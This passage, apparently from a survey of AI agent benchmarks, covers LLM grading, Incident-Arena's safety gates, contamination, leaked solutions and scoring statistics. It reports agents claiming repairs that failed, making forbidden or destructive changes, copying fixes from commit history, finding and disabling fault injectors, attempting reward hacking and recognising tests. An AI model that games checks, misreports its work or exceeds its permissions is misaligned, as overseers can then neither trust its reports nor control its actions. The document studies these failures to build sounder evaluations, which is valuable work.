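The simplest method compares the answer with a fixed label. Suppose the label for the web shop is "network misconfiguration" and the agent answers "the cart service forwards requests to a port where nothing is listening". The answer is more precise than the label but doesn't match it. Clark and colleagues report that exact matching often scored correct diagnoses as wrong, because labels can be ambiguous and overlap. ITBench instead compares the answer with a map of how the failure spreads through the system. Clark and colleagues rejected this method too, because people have to draw a detailed map for every problem and easily make mistakes.

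SREGym uses a judging model with a checklist. The model receives the agent's diagnosis and a reference description of the fault, and answers nine yes-or-no questions with evidence for each:

| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Location | Does the diagnosis name the component where the fault began? Does it distinguish that component from those that failed as a result? Does it avoid naming a healthy component as the origin? |
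| Nature of the fault | Does it identify the right mechanism, such as a wrong port? Does it give concrete details, such as the port number? Does it avoid naming an unrelated type of fault? |
| Scope | Does it avoid blaming components that were not involved? Does it include all that were? Does it describe the effects correctly? |

The score for a group, *s*, is the share of its three questions answered with yes. The three groups have equal weight, so the total is

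*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) / 3,

which equals the number of yes answers divided by nine. The pass mark is 7/9. A diagnosis that fails a whole group can reach at most (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 6/9, so it can't pass.

In the web shop, an agent might blame a firewall rule for the lost cart requests. Even with the right component and symptoms, it would lose all three points for the nature of the fault and fail with 6/9. Another agent might recognize that a port is wrong but not give its number, and omit one affected service. It would lose two points and pass. The checklist is also fairly lenient towards agents that name too many causes. An agent that names the true cause but also blames a healthy service could lose one point under location and one under scope, and still pass with 7/9.

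To test the judge, Clark and colleagues had a human expert grade 100 diagnoses. The default judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached the same verdict on 95 of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, κ = (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90, which is the published value. Clark and colleagues also tried two other judges:

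| Pair | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the expert | 95% | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 and the expert | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and the expert | 85% | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 0.94 |

Clark and colleagues conclude that the verdict depends mainly on the checklist, not the choice of model. The figures only partly support this. GPT-5.4 contradicted the expert on 15 diagnoses, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on five. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 agree with each other more than either does with the expert, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also powered two of the four agents it graded, and we can't tell from an overall agreement rate whether it favoured them. With only one expert, we also don't know how often two people would agree.

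Cloud-OpsBench's evidence graphs are meant to show how the agent arrived at its final answer, which even a perfect judge of that answer could not show. Incident-Arena does not grade diagnoses at all, because Fu and colleagues found text-matching rules brittle and considered a judging model's rubric too subjective. Its verifier uses only measurements of the system.

### Two gates: Incident-Arena

Incident-Arena has 20 tasks on three applications. Thirteen use the chat service modelled on Slack, six use the business program ERPNext, and one uses Saleor, software for online shops. Twelve tasks contain more than one fault. In one ERPNext task, users can't create new records and background jobs fail, because the builders planted one fault in the database's access rights and another in the job queue's settings.

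The builders measure the healthy application under heavy and light traffic, and use the results to set the limits a repaired system has to meet. Besides response times and error rates, they check the data, for example whether a record can be read back right after a user saves it, and whether messages arrive in order and without duplicates. Fu and colleagues fixed the limits before the first trial, so they couldn't adjust them to the agents' results.

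Grading has several steps:

1. The agent declares that it has finished, or its hour runs out.
2. The harness shuts the agent down, so the system has to stay healthy without it.
3. The harness waits for the next full cycle of simulated traffic to begin. This prevents an agent from choosing a quiet moment to be graded.
4. For 180 seconds, the *outcome gate* measures response times, errors and successful requests while new traffic arrives.
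5. The *safety gate* restarts the affected service or triggers the fault's conditions again, and checks that the repair is still in place.
6. The safety gate also checks that the agent changed only what the task permits and that protected data and safeguards are intact.

A trial passes only if it passes both gates, and missing evidence counts as a failure. The safety gate is meant to reject shortcuts such as emptying a queue, switching off traffic or granting access too broadly. For example, if a database account lacks permission to create records, an agent could restore that permission or give the account every permission. Either change would let users create records again, but the second would also weaken security.

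During the main experiment, Fu and colleagues again tested the reference fix and a no-op run on all 20 tasks. The reference fix passed both gates every time, and the no-op run always failed. They ran each only once per task, so this check would easily miss a gate that occasionally rejects a correct repair at random.

A separate experiment tested whether an agent's mistaken report could get past the verifier. In a modified ERPNext task, an outside process restored the database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault because a test write to the database had happened to succeed before the fault returned. The outcome checks rejected all 11, but a verifier that tested the database only once could have accepted them for the same reason.

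Three minutes is still a short time for some failures. The defects in DevOps-Gym's monitoring tasks take 5 to 15 minutes to show up, so a slow memory leak could pass the outcome gate. Recreating the fault's conditions helps only if the builder knows how to trigger the failure quickly. A benchmark such as SRE-Marathon, where new faults keep arriving, has no final state to grade this way, so it needs a different kind of score.

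### Correct repairs that failed

Fu and colleagues ran ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, three times per task, for 3,000 trials in total. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting, had a pass rate of 64.3%, although the paper's task-by-task breakdown gives 60.0%. Averaged over all effort settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0%, and Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest rate at 25.6%. More reasoning helped little; among the eight models with the same five settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

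Of the 3,000 trials, 1,139 passed both gates, 625 passed neither, and 1,236 passed only one. Those 1,236 trials make up two thirds of the failures, and each would have passed if the verifier had used only the gate that trial passed.

To find out why agents failed, Fu and colleagues searched each trial's record for the actions in the reference fix. The agents usually found the right approach quickly, taking the first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials, they carried out every action in the reference fix, but only 966 of these trials (59%) passed.

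In 340 of the 672 failures, the agent broke no safety rule, but the service was still outside its healthy limits. Sometimes the agent had stopped too soon, while a queue was still emptying or a program was restarting. More often, the agent had fixed the fault but not the damage the fault had already caused, such as a backlog or duplicated records. Most of these systems did not recover during the three minutes of grading. Waiting longer might have helped where the agent had stopped too soon, but the damaged systems also needed a cleanup.

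In another 329 trials, the agent failed a safety check, usually because it had made a further change after the correct one. The most common mistake, in 145 trials, was to move a maintenance job from one unsafe second to another. The job disrupted the service whenever the two collided. In 38 trials, the agent corrected the limit on a service's database connections, then raised it above the permitted maximum.

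Fu and colleagues conclude that agents are held back mainly by not knowing when to stop. Agents that made no more changes after completing the fix passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that kept making changes. Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 71.7% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 18.6% of the time. Harder tasks don't fully explain the difference, since it also appeared within 11 of the 12 tasks that had enough trials to compare.

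These comparisons don't show that stopping earlier would have helped, though. Within the same task, an agent whose repair works at once has no reason to continue, while one that still sees errors keeps investigating, so the delay may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause. The 145 failures with the maintenance job are better evidence, because in those the agent's own later change broke the rule.

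Many agents also stopped after repairing only part of the problem. On the 12 tasks with several faults, agents carried out part of the reference fix in 595 trials. They declared the repair complete in 549 of these, but only 15 passed.

Across all failed trials, the most common problems were as follows. A trial can appear in more than one row.

| Problem | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| A planted fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
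| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The service was outside its healthy limits when the agent declared success | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps before it declared success | 317 |

The counts in this analysis are approximate. It covers 1,948 distinct failed trials, 87 more than the verdicts of the two gates imply.

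Agents passed a task about login delays in 115 of 150 trials, but they passed "split sequencer" in only 2 of 150. The fault in that task is in the part of the chat service that puts messages in order. Repairs on tasks of this kind often left duplicate or inconsistent records.

### Can a list of permitted changes reject a good repair?

A list of permitted changes protects against agents that fix one thing and break another, but it can also reject a valid repair, as an overly strict unit test can. The builder writes the list with known repairs in mind, and an agent may find another one. Running the reference fix and a no-op doesn't test for this, because neither is an unexpected repair.

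Incident-Arena's results show that different repairs can pass the same task. In the "distractor volume" task, 40 of 150 trials passed, but agents carried out the full reference fix in only about 4, so at least 36 passed with a different repair. Across the benchmark, however, only 73 of the 1,329 trials without the full reference fix passed, and most of those passes appear to come from this task and two about slow logins. On the other 17 tasks, agents almost never passed without the reference fix.

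That could be fair. If a service has too few database connections, raising the limit may be the only real repair, so any working solution will include it. But the same result would occur if the list excluded good alternatives.

The 448 trials with forbidden changes suggest where grading mistakes are most likely. Fu and colleagues could identify which setting the agent changed in 439 of them. In 261, the agent changed a different part of the system from the one with the fault, and in 51 it changed protected settings of the database server. A company could reasonably object to many of these changes. In another 70 trials, the agent changed a neighbouring setting in the right part of the system, and in 57 it changed the right setting by too much. Some of these 127 changes may have been reasonable repairs that the builders hadn't foreseen.

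What the agent knows also matters. Incident-Arena puts as little information as possible in its instructions and hides its checks. An engineer at a company, however, can usually look up or ask which changes need approval. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents overstepped their limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs when the instructions left those limits unclear. If an agent can't find out about a limit, exceeding it is weak evidence of carelessness.

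Builders could reduce the problem by stating the limits in the instruction, or by setting the agent's access rights to block forbidden changes. They could also ask engineers who haven't seen the reference fix to repair the system, as Dan and colleagues did for the revised tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If the verifier rejects a repair that other engineers consider sound, the list is too narrow.

### How often do agents repair safely?

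*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 106 scenarios in which a PostgreSQL database develops a problem while in use. An agent succeeds if it keeps to the safety constraints and either the database measurably recovers or the fault is gone. Human database administrators succeeded in 93.4% of the scenarios, and the best automated system in 17.9%.

The high human score suggests that a good repair can satisfy the constraints, so the verifier is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues tested eight automated systems once on each scenario, for a total of 848 runs. The systems diagnosed the problem correctly in 32.7% of runs, repaired it in 19.6% and repaired it safely in 12.4%. If the 19.6% includes every safe repair, more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety constraint. The rate of safe repairs was 19.6% on easy scenarios and 7.6% on hard ones.

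These results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better. On DiagDBench, published that November, an agent using GPT-6 Astra scored 56.24 out of 100, while most other agents scored below 45. But that score combines the database's performance after the repair with a judging model's marks for the agent's report, including marks for safety, so it can't be compared with DBA-Bench's 17.9%, which is a rate of safe repairs.

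In one InfraBench task, an agent deleted a live copy of a database's records. In another, agents restored trust between two parts of a data-sharing network but made one of the machines unreachable. Gao and colleagues look for such harm in two ways. A judging model reviews the agent's commands, and the verifier checks the result, for example whether the original data is still there. They treat a flagged command only as a reason to look more closely, but a failed check as proof that the agent broke something. Checking the result also avoids penalizing a risky-looking command that did no harm.

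Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* that models often propose the wrong repair even when their diagnosis is correct. They recorded 302 incidents in Online Boutique and asked models for a diagnosis and a repair plan. A plan consists of an operation (such as a restart), the service it applies to, and any other details it needs. It counts as valid if it matches an entry in the incident's list of valid plans. Five models with access to retrieved reference material identified the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of the incidents. Even when they correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62.0% of their plans were invalid.

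Much of this gap comes from faults in DNS, the system that services use to look up one another's addresses. None of the five models produced a valid plan for any of the 96 DNS incidents. A valid DNS repair has to name the connection that needs fixing, and the models' plans often left this out. The best model, GLM, produced valid plans for 60.3% of all incidents, or 88% of those that didn't involve DNS. An agent on a live system might notice the missing detail when its command fails, and add it.

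Qi and colleagues also tested the plans of one model, Qwen, on a live cluster. All 146 of its valid plans restored the service within 75 seconds, which is good evidence that the plans on the list work. But Qi and colleagues counted a recovery only if the plan was on the list, so the experiment can't show whether any of the other 156 plans would have worked.

In SREGym, by comparison, agents repaired the live system in 68% to 89% of the runs where they had diagnosed the fault correctly. The two studies differ in their faults, models and tasks. SREGym's agents could see whether a repair had worked and try again, while Qi and colleagues' models had to write a complete plan in advance. The figures from Qi and colleagues therefore probably overstate how often an agent would fail to repair a fault after finding its cause.

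## How do builders keep the answer away from the agent?

Even a sound verifier can produce a misleading score if the agent didn't work out the answer itself. The model may have seen the solution in training. The agent may be able to find it during the task, for instance in the repository's history or on a website. Or the environment may expose the verifier or the tool that injects the fault, which can let the agent pass without solving the task. Each problem needs its own defence. Blocking internet access, for example, doesn't remove a solution the model saw in training.

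### What models remember from training

OpenAI became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests depend on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and decided to implement it.

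For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each reference fix and 15 turns to draw out details. One judging model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. Each of the three questioned models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

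In one published example, GPT-5.2 received a hint about Django logins without a username and wrote the exact condition the developers had added, which also covers a missing password. But it put the condition a few lines too early, before Django looks for the username under another name, so the recalled patch might reject valid logins. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that a fix to Astropy had removed. This is weaker evidence, because those lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix. OpenAI gives no count of affected tasks, so the probe shows that exposure exists but not how much it raises scores.

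Exposure helps most on underspecified tasks. Suppose a model would pass a task with probability *p* without remembering it, and has a probability *m* of remembering enough to pass. Memory then raises its chance of passing by

*m*(1 − *p*).

If the model already solves a clear task 90% of the time, memory can add at most 10 percentage points. If the tests require a name that nobody could guess, *p* is close to zero and the gain is almost equal to *m*. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so memory of these tasks alone could have added up to about six points to GPT-5.2's overall score.

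Outsiders can't search a company's training data, so they have to rely on indirect signs. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths from training data up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for external files. The second figure suggests that models can often guess a path, so only the gap between the two is evidence of memory. Another method measures how predictable a text is to a model, but most models available only through a company's interface don't provide the necessary probabilities.

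*Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving a model the same task in separate sessions. A model that has memorized the solution should repeat the same answer, while the answers of one that works it out each time should vary somewhat. This test seems less reliable for short fixes, because two developers who had never seen the fix for Django's username check might well write the same two lines.

OpenAI advises builders to password-protect published tasks, and advises AI companies to filter out any file that contains a *canary string*, a unique marker that identifies benchmark material. But these measures protect only the benchmark's own files. Django's public release notes also mention `edit_only`, so a model can learn the answer without seeing the benchmark.

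### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have trained on a fix that developers wrote after its release. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) therefore collect new tasks continuously for *SWE-rebench* and compare the dates of each issue and pull request with each model's release date. On their leaderboard, they mark a result as potentially contaminated if it includes issues older than the model's release.

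In 2025, they compared open models on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April of that year:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

The later version of DeepSeek-V3 gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and nothing on the newer tasks, as one would expect if it had learned more about the benchmark without getting better at software engineering. But its scores on the newer tasks have standard errors of about 1 to 1.5 points, which could hide a small real gain.

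The lower scores on new tasks may not come from contamination. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) introduced a similar collection, SWE-bench-Live, and planned monthly updates. Its first release had 1,319 tasks from issues posted between January 2024 and April 2025. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of these tasks. If memory of individual fixes explained the gap, the agent should have done better on older issues, which the model was more likely to have seen, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend across five quarters.

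The agent resolved 23.0% of tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.9% of tasks from other projects. The difference could reflect familiarity with the projects, but 23.0% is little more than half of the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified.

Task size probably explains much of the gap. The average reference fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 103 lines in 3.3 files, while SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of short tasks. The agent solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in a single file, and none of those whose fix changed seven or more files.

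Human review may also account for some of the gap, since OpenAI's engineers had removed many unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues can't review thousands of new tasks by hand, so they trained a model to predict those engineers' judgments. The model was 67% accurate on whether a task's tests were fair and 79% accurate on whether the issue was clear. However, about 80% of the issues in the clarity sample had the same label, so giving every issue that label would have been about as accurate.

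Refreshing a benchmark also makes scores harder to compare, because one model's score may come from April's tasks and another's from September's. The maintainers have to rerun older models on each new set, for as long as those models remain available. They also need a steady supply of new tasks, because newer models may have been trained on data that includes the old ones.

### Private code and newly written tasks

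Builders can also avoid contamination by using code that was never public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks from private codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. The agent has to restore the tax for businesses that calculate it in different ways, without taxing exempt customers. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored highest, at 38.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex lowest, at 16.2%.

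Keeping tests private prevents outsiders from checking them. Specific Labs requires its instructions to state any behaviour that the verifier checks, unless the agent can reasonably discover it. SWE-Bench Pro's builders also tried to state such requirements, but they left some out, which auditors found because they could read the tasks. Real-SWE is also so small that each task is worth ten points of the score. Unless the builder runs the model on its own computers, every trial sends private code to the company that operates the model.

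Newly written tasks, like those in DeepSWE, have no earlier solution that could be in a model's training data. But experienced developers have to spend time writing them, and the tasks can enter training data once they are published. Cognition, an AI company, has therefore not released the 132 tasks in its benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, which makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check.

Replacing benchmarks quickly also makes scores harder to compare over time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, its index included a subset of SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026, DeepSWE from June, FrontierCode from October and a new version of FrontierCode from November. If an agent's index score changed between May and November, the change in tasks could be the reason.

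### Solutions within reach

A repository restored to an old commit may still contain its later history, including the fix, unless the builder removes that history. SWE-Bench Pro's images included the full history. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve's May 2026 audit found agents passing by reading the fix in that history. This happened in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed from two versions of Claude Opus. Artificial Analysis removed its SWE-Bench Pro subset the following month, although its version history doesn't give a reason.

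The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, saw the same problem in its own runs. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that agents with a command line could find fixes in the repository's commit history or on the internet. CAIS now gives agents a repository with only one commit and blocks access to GitHub. It warns that stronger models may find other routes, and that other copies of the benchmark may still have the flaw.

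Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a different compromise in how the organisation runs that benchmark. Epoch AI removes only the repository history later than the original issue and blocks all network access. The agent keeps the older history, which engineers often consult to find out why someone wrote the code a certain way, but it can't look up documentation online as an engineer normally would.

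Blocking particular websites keeps documentation available, but the builder may overlook a site that holds a copy of the solution. Allowing only approved sites is safer, though the builder has to check those too, since a package registry may offer a later, fixed release of the software.

Artificial Analysis allows internet access for FrontierCode, then uses a program to scan the record of each attempt for signs that the agent looked up the original solution. Clear cases score zero, and a judging model reviews the doubtful ones. For Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of 66 command-line tasks, another judging model reads the full record of every attempt that passes. An agent may read a library's documentation and write its own solution, or search for the answer without finding it. An agent that obtains the reference solution scores zero, even if it rewrites the code. Allowing internet access preserves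 more of an engineer's normal working conditions, but it makes the score depend on whether the review catches every copied answer.

The instruction can also contain the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a manual review by Aleithan and colleagues in which 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches involved solutions given in the issue or its comments. Such tasks can be realistic, since users sometimes suggest a fix when they report a bug. But these tasks test whether an agent can apply a suggestion, which is easier than finding the cause.

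### Fault injectors that the agent can see

Operations benchmarks can be contaminated too. SREGym is open source, and Clark and colleagues print an example of its code that includes the root-cause description used by the judging model. A later model could learn such descriptions in training. Fu and colleagues use public applications in Incident-Arena but inject new faults into them, so a model may have seen the software in training but not the faults.

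A live environment has another weakness, because the tool that causes the failure is running while the agent works. According to Clark and colleagues, fault injectors in AIOpsLab and ITBench run as identifiable pods that an agent can find and disable. SREGym hides its injection tools from the agent behind a *proxy*, a program that passes requests between the agent and the cluster.

Recordings can preserve the same clue. Some failures in the ITBench recordings that Kuvshinova and Jin used come from Chaos Mesh. The labelled root cause of these failures is the Chaos Mesh object itself, which the agent can see in the evidence. Chaos Mesh injects symptoms, so the application may have no defect to label as the root cause instead.

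Kuvshinova and Jin found that hints in their agent's prompt raised its score. They used F1 to measure how well the agent named root causes. F1 reaches 1 only if an agent names every true cause and nothing else. On 19 recorded incidents, average F1 rose from 0.68 for an earlier version of the agent to 0.95 for a later one. When they removed hints about particular kinds of fault from the later version's prompt, its score fell to 0.70.

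Without the hints, the agent still solved all five Chaos Mesh incidents in the set, while the earlier version had solved none. Kuvshinova and Jin therefore treat these successes as evidence that the agent can identify the injector, not that it can find a hidden cause from symptoms. Parts of the agent's code still contained details specific to Chaos Mesh.

In a further experiment, Kuvshinova and Jin hid the injector in twelve Chaos Mesh incidents and asked the agent for the first affected service instead. The agent found that service in eight incidents and achieved a perfect F1 in five, which suggests that it had some diagnostic ability without seeing the injector. But the researchers chose the new labels themselves, changed part of the agent and ran each incident only once, so the result can't show how much the visible injector had raised the original score.

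### Separating the agent from the grader

*Reward hacking* means passing a check without showing the ability the check is meant to measure, for example by changing the tests. Hiding the test files until the agent has finished prevents some of this. But the verifier may have to run a program the agent wrote, and if that program has the verifier's access rights, it could interfere with the result. Terminal-Bench 4.1 runs such programs in a separate process under an account with few rights. According to Artificial Analysis, this version also fixes verifiers that had rejected valid solutions.

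Incident-Arena runs the agent in its own pod, without access to the verifier's passwords or files. The agent reads metrics and logs through a read-only interface, so it can't alter the evidence or find private grading data. The environment has internet access during automated setup. Before the agent starts, a filter is applied that allows connections only to the services that run the models and to sites that distribute software packages, and blocks sites that host source code.

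The agent's permissions depend on the task:

- With *confined* access, it can use only certain diagnostic and repair tools and can't open a command line inside the application.
- With *shell-visible* access, it can also use a restricted command line in selected pods, where most files are read-only.
- With *build-capable* access, it can edit the source code of one service and rebuild it.

If a fault develops during the run, Fu and colleagues let the agent access it through the shell only when the mechanism that triggers it doesn't reveal the answer. Narrow permissions make shortcuts harder, but they also rule out some repairs that an engineer with full access might choose. In InfraBench, Gao and colleagues instead gave agents administrator rights, which allows more repairs and gives the verifier more to check.

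Builders can't foresee every shortcut, so Fu and colleagues had several agents attack each task before release. Some looked for ways to pass without a proper repair, and others looked for unfair demands in the task or its verifier. In an earlier version of one task, a flaw in the environment let an agent run its own commands on the grading pod. The reference fix and no-op run would not normally reveal such a flaw, because neither involves an attempt to cheat.

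Fu and colleagues still found attempted reward hacking by every model in the main experiment. They define an attempt broadly, including searches for solution files that didn't affect the result. GPT-6 Astra, one of the tested models, scored the attempts for suspicious behaviour. Other judging models sometimes disagreed strongly with one another, so the measured rates are uncertain. Fu and colleagues also cite SWE-Marathon's finding that agents bypassed a verifier in 10.2% of attempts.

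### Models that recognise a test

An agent with no access to the answer may still notice that it is being tested. If it then works more carefully than it would for a customer, or concentrates on what a grader might check, its score will be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished evaluations from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.83. Given one random example of each, the model would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

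Fu and colleagues try to make Incident-Arena's instructions read like a coworker's request. They remove headings, other formatting and phrasing typical of AI-written text. The agent receives only the information it needs, the time limit and directions for submitting its work.

These last two items are clues, since an engineer's colleague rarely sets a one-hour limit and explains how to submit a repair. Some defences against cheating may also be clues. Real companies restrict network access and permissions too, but an agent may become suspicious if the restrictions don't fit the rest of the system. Fu and colleagues say that artificial interfaces and small inconsistencies can make a model suspect a test, and a builder can't remove those by rewording the instruction.

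## How many runs does a trustworthy score need?

Two runs of the same agent on the same benchmark will usually produce different scores. A language model's output is partly random, and an early difference can lead the agent to a different solution. The score also depends on the builder's choice of tasks, the agent scaffold, faults in the harness or network, and how much memory, processing power and time each attempt gets. More runs reduce only some of this variation.

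### The error from a small set of tasks

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work its builder could have chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for an agent that attempts *n* independent tasks once each and passes a share *p* of them:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At a pass rate of 50%, this gives:

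| Benchmark | Tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Incident-Arena | 20 | ±22 points |
| SREGym | 90 | ±10 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | ±2.0 points |

Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage tripled once he accounted for the shared passages. Django and SymPy supply more than half of SWE-bench's tasks, and 13 of Incident-Arena's 20 tasks use the same chat service, so the real intervals are probably wider than those in the table.

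### What repeated trials can fix

With *K* trials of each task, the variance of the score is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

*V* measures how much the agent's true pass rate differs from task to task, and *W* measures how much its results vary by chance on the same task. Repeating each task reduces only the variance from *W*. If the true pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, *V* would be 1/12 and *W* would be 1/6, so even unlimited trials per task would remove only two thirds of the variance.

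Agents often get the same result each time they attempt a task, so repeating runs removes even less noise from the score. *Contain, Conform, Compare* describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. The experiment's record (2026) shows that the agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35.

In Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra attempted each of the 20 tasks 15 times, three times at each of five effort settings. Fu and colleagues give its pass rate as 59.0%, with a 95% interval from 43.0% to 74.3%. Treating the 300 trials as independent would give an interval of less than 6 points either way, which is far too narrow. From the pass rates on individual tasks, *V* is about 0.13 and *W* about 0.12, which gives these intervals:

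| Trials per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±22 points |
| 3 | ±18 points |
| 15 | ±16 points |
| Unlimited | ±16 points |

By the same calculation, 300 different tasks attempted once each would give an interval of about 6 points either way.

Fu and colleagues calculated their interval with a *bootstrap* over tasks. A computer draws 20 tasks at random from the original 20, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the trials of each task drawn, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting scores. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment. Drawing individual trials instead of whole tasks would ignore this connection.

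Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two agents on a fixed set of tasks, because the choice of tasks then adds no error. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified for three open models, each run ten times with every combination of two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, a typical value in these results, the interval around the difference between two agents is 4.2 points either way after one run each and 1.9 points after five. A single-run improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

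Runs still varied with the temperature set to zero, partly because of rounding and parallel processing in the software that runs the models. One model's average also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so the setting had changed the agent being tested.

Repeats also show how consistent an agent is, which matters to a team that wants to rely on it during an outage. GPT-6 Astra passes 59% of single attempts in Incident-Arena, but the estimated chance that three attempts at the same task all succeed is 41%.

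Comparing two agents task by task can reduce the error further if they find the same tasks hard. This barely helps with Incident-Arena's two leading models, because they find different tasks hard. On the "distractor volume" task, GPT-6 Astra passed 14 of 15 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4. On a task with three faults in the chat service, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13 and GPT-6 Astra passed none. GPT-6 Astra is five points ahead overall, but the interval for that lead, calculated from the paired task results, is still about 20 points either way, so the benchmark can't establish which model is better at such work in general.

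### Memory, processors and time

Container software reserves a set amount of memory for each container and kills the container if it reaches a separate limit. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic reports that when it set both to the amount Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends for each task, a brief spike in memory use could kill a container in which the agent was working normally. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of pod errors, and the scores didn't match the official leaderboard, whose provider tolerates brief spikes.

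Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource configurations. It reports these results for three of them:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About +2 points, within chance variation |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Tripling the limit prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised success by almost four more points, although infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. Most of that gain must have come from solutions that need more resources, so the test had become easier.

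In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing Python's usual data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory, so which approach succeeds depends on the limit.

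Memory seems to matter less on SWE-bench. Across 227 tasks, each attempted ten times, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory, which is close to what chance could produce. Anthropic recommends setting the kill limit above the reserved amount, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. It also advises readers to distrust leads below three points unless the configurations match. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, about 6 points either way when comparing two separately published single-run scores near 50% on SWE-bench Verified.

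A time limit can also favour one agent over another. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave coding agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for four scientific tasks. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. The researchers recommend about five runs for comparing configurations.

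In a quarter to a third of their failed trials in Incident-Arena, the two GPT-6 models never declared that they had finished. For most other models, the share was below a tenth. A two-hour limit might therefore raise the GPT-6 scores more than the others.

### Keeping infrastructure out of the score

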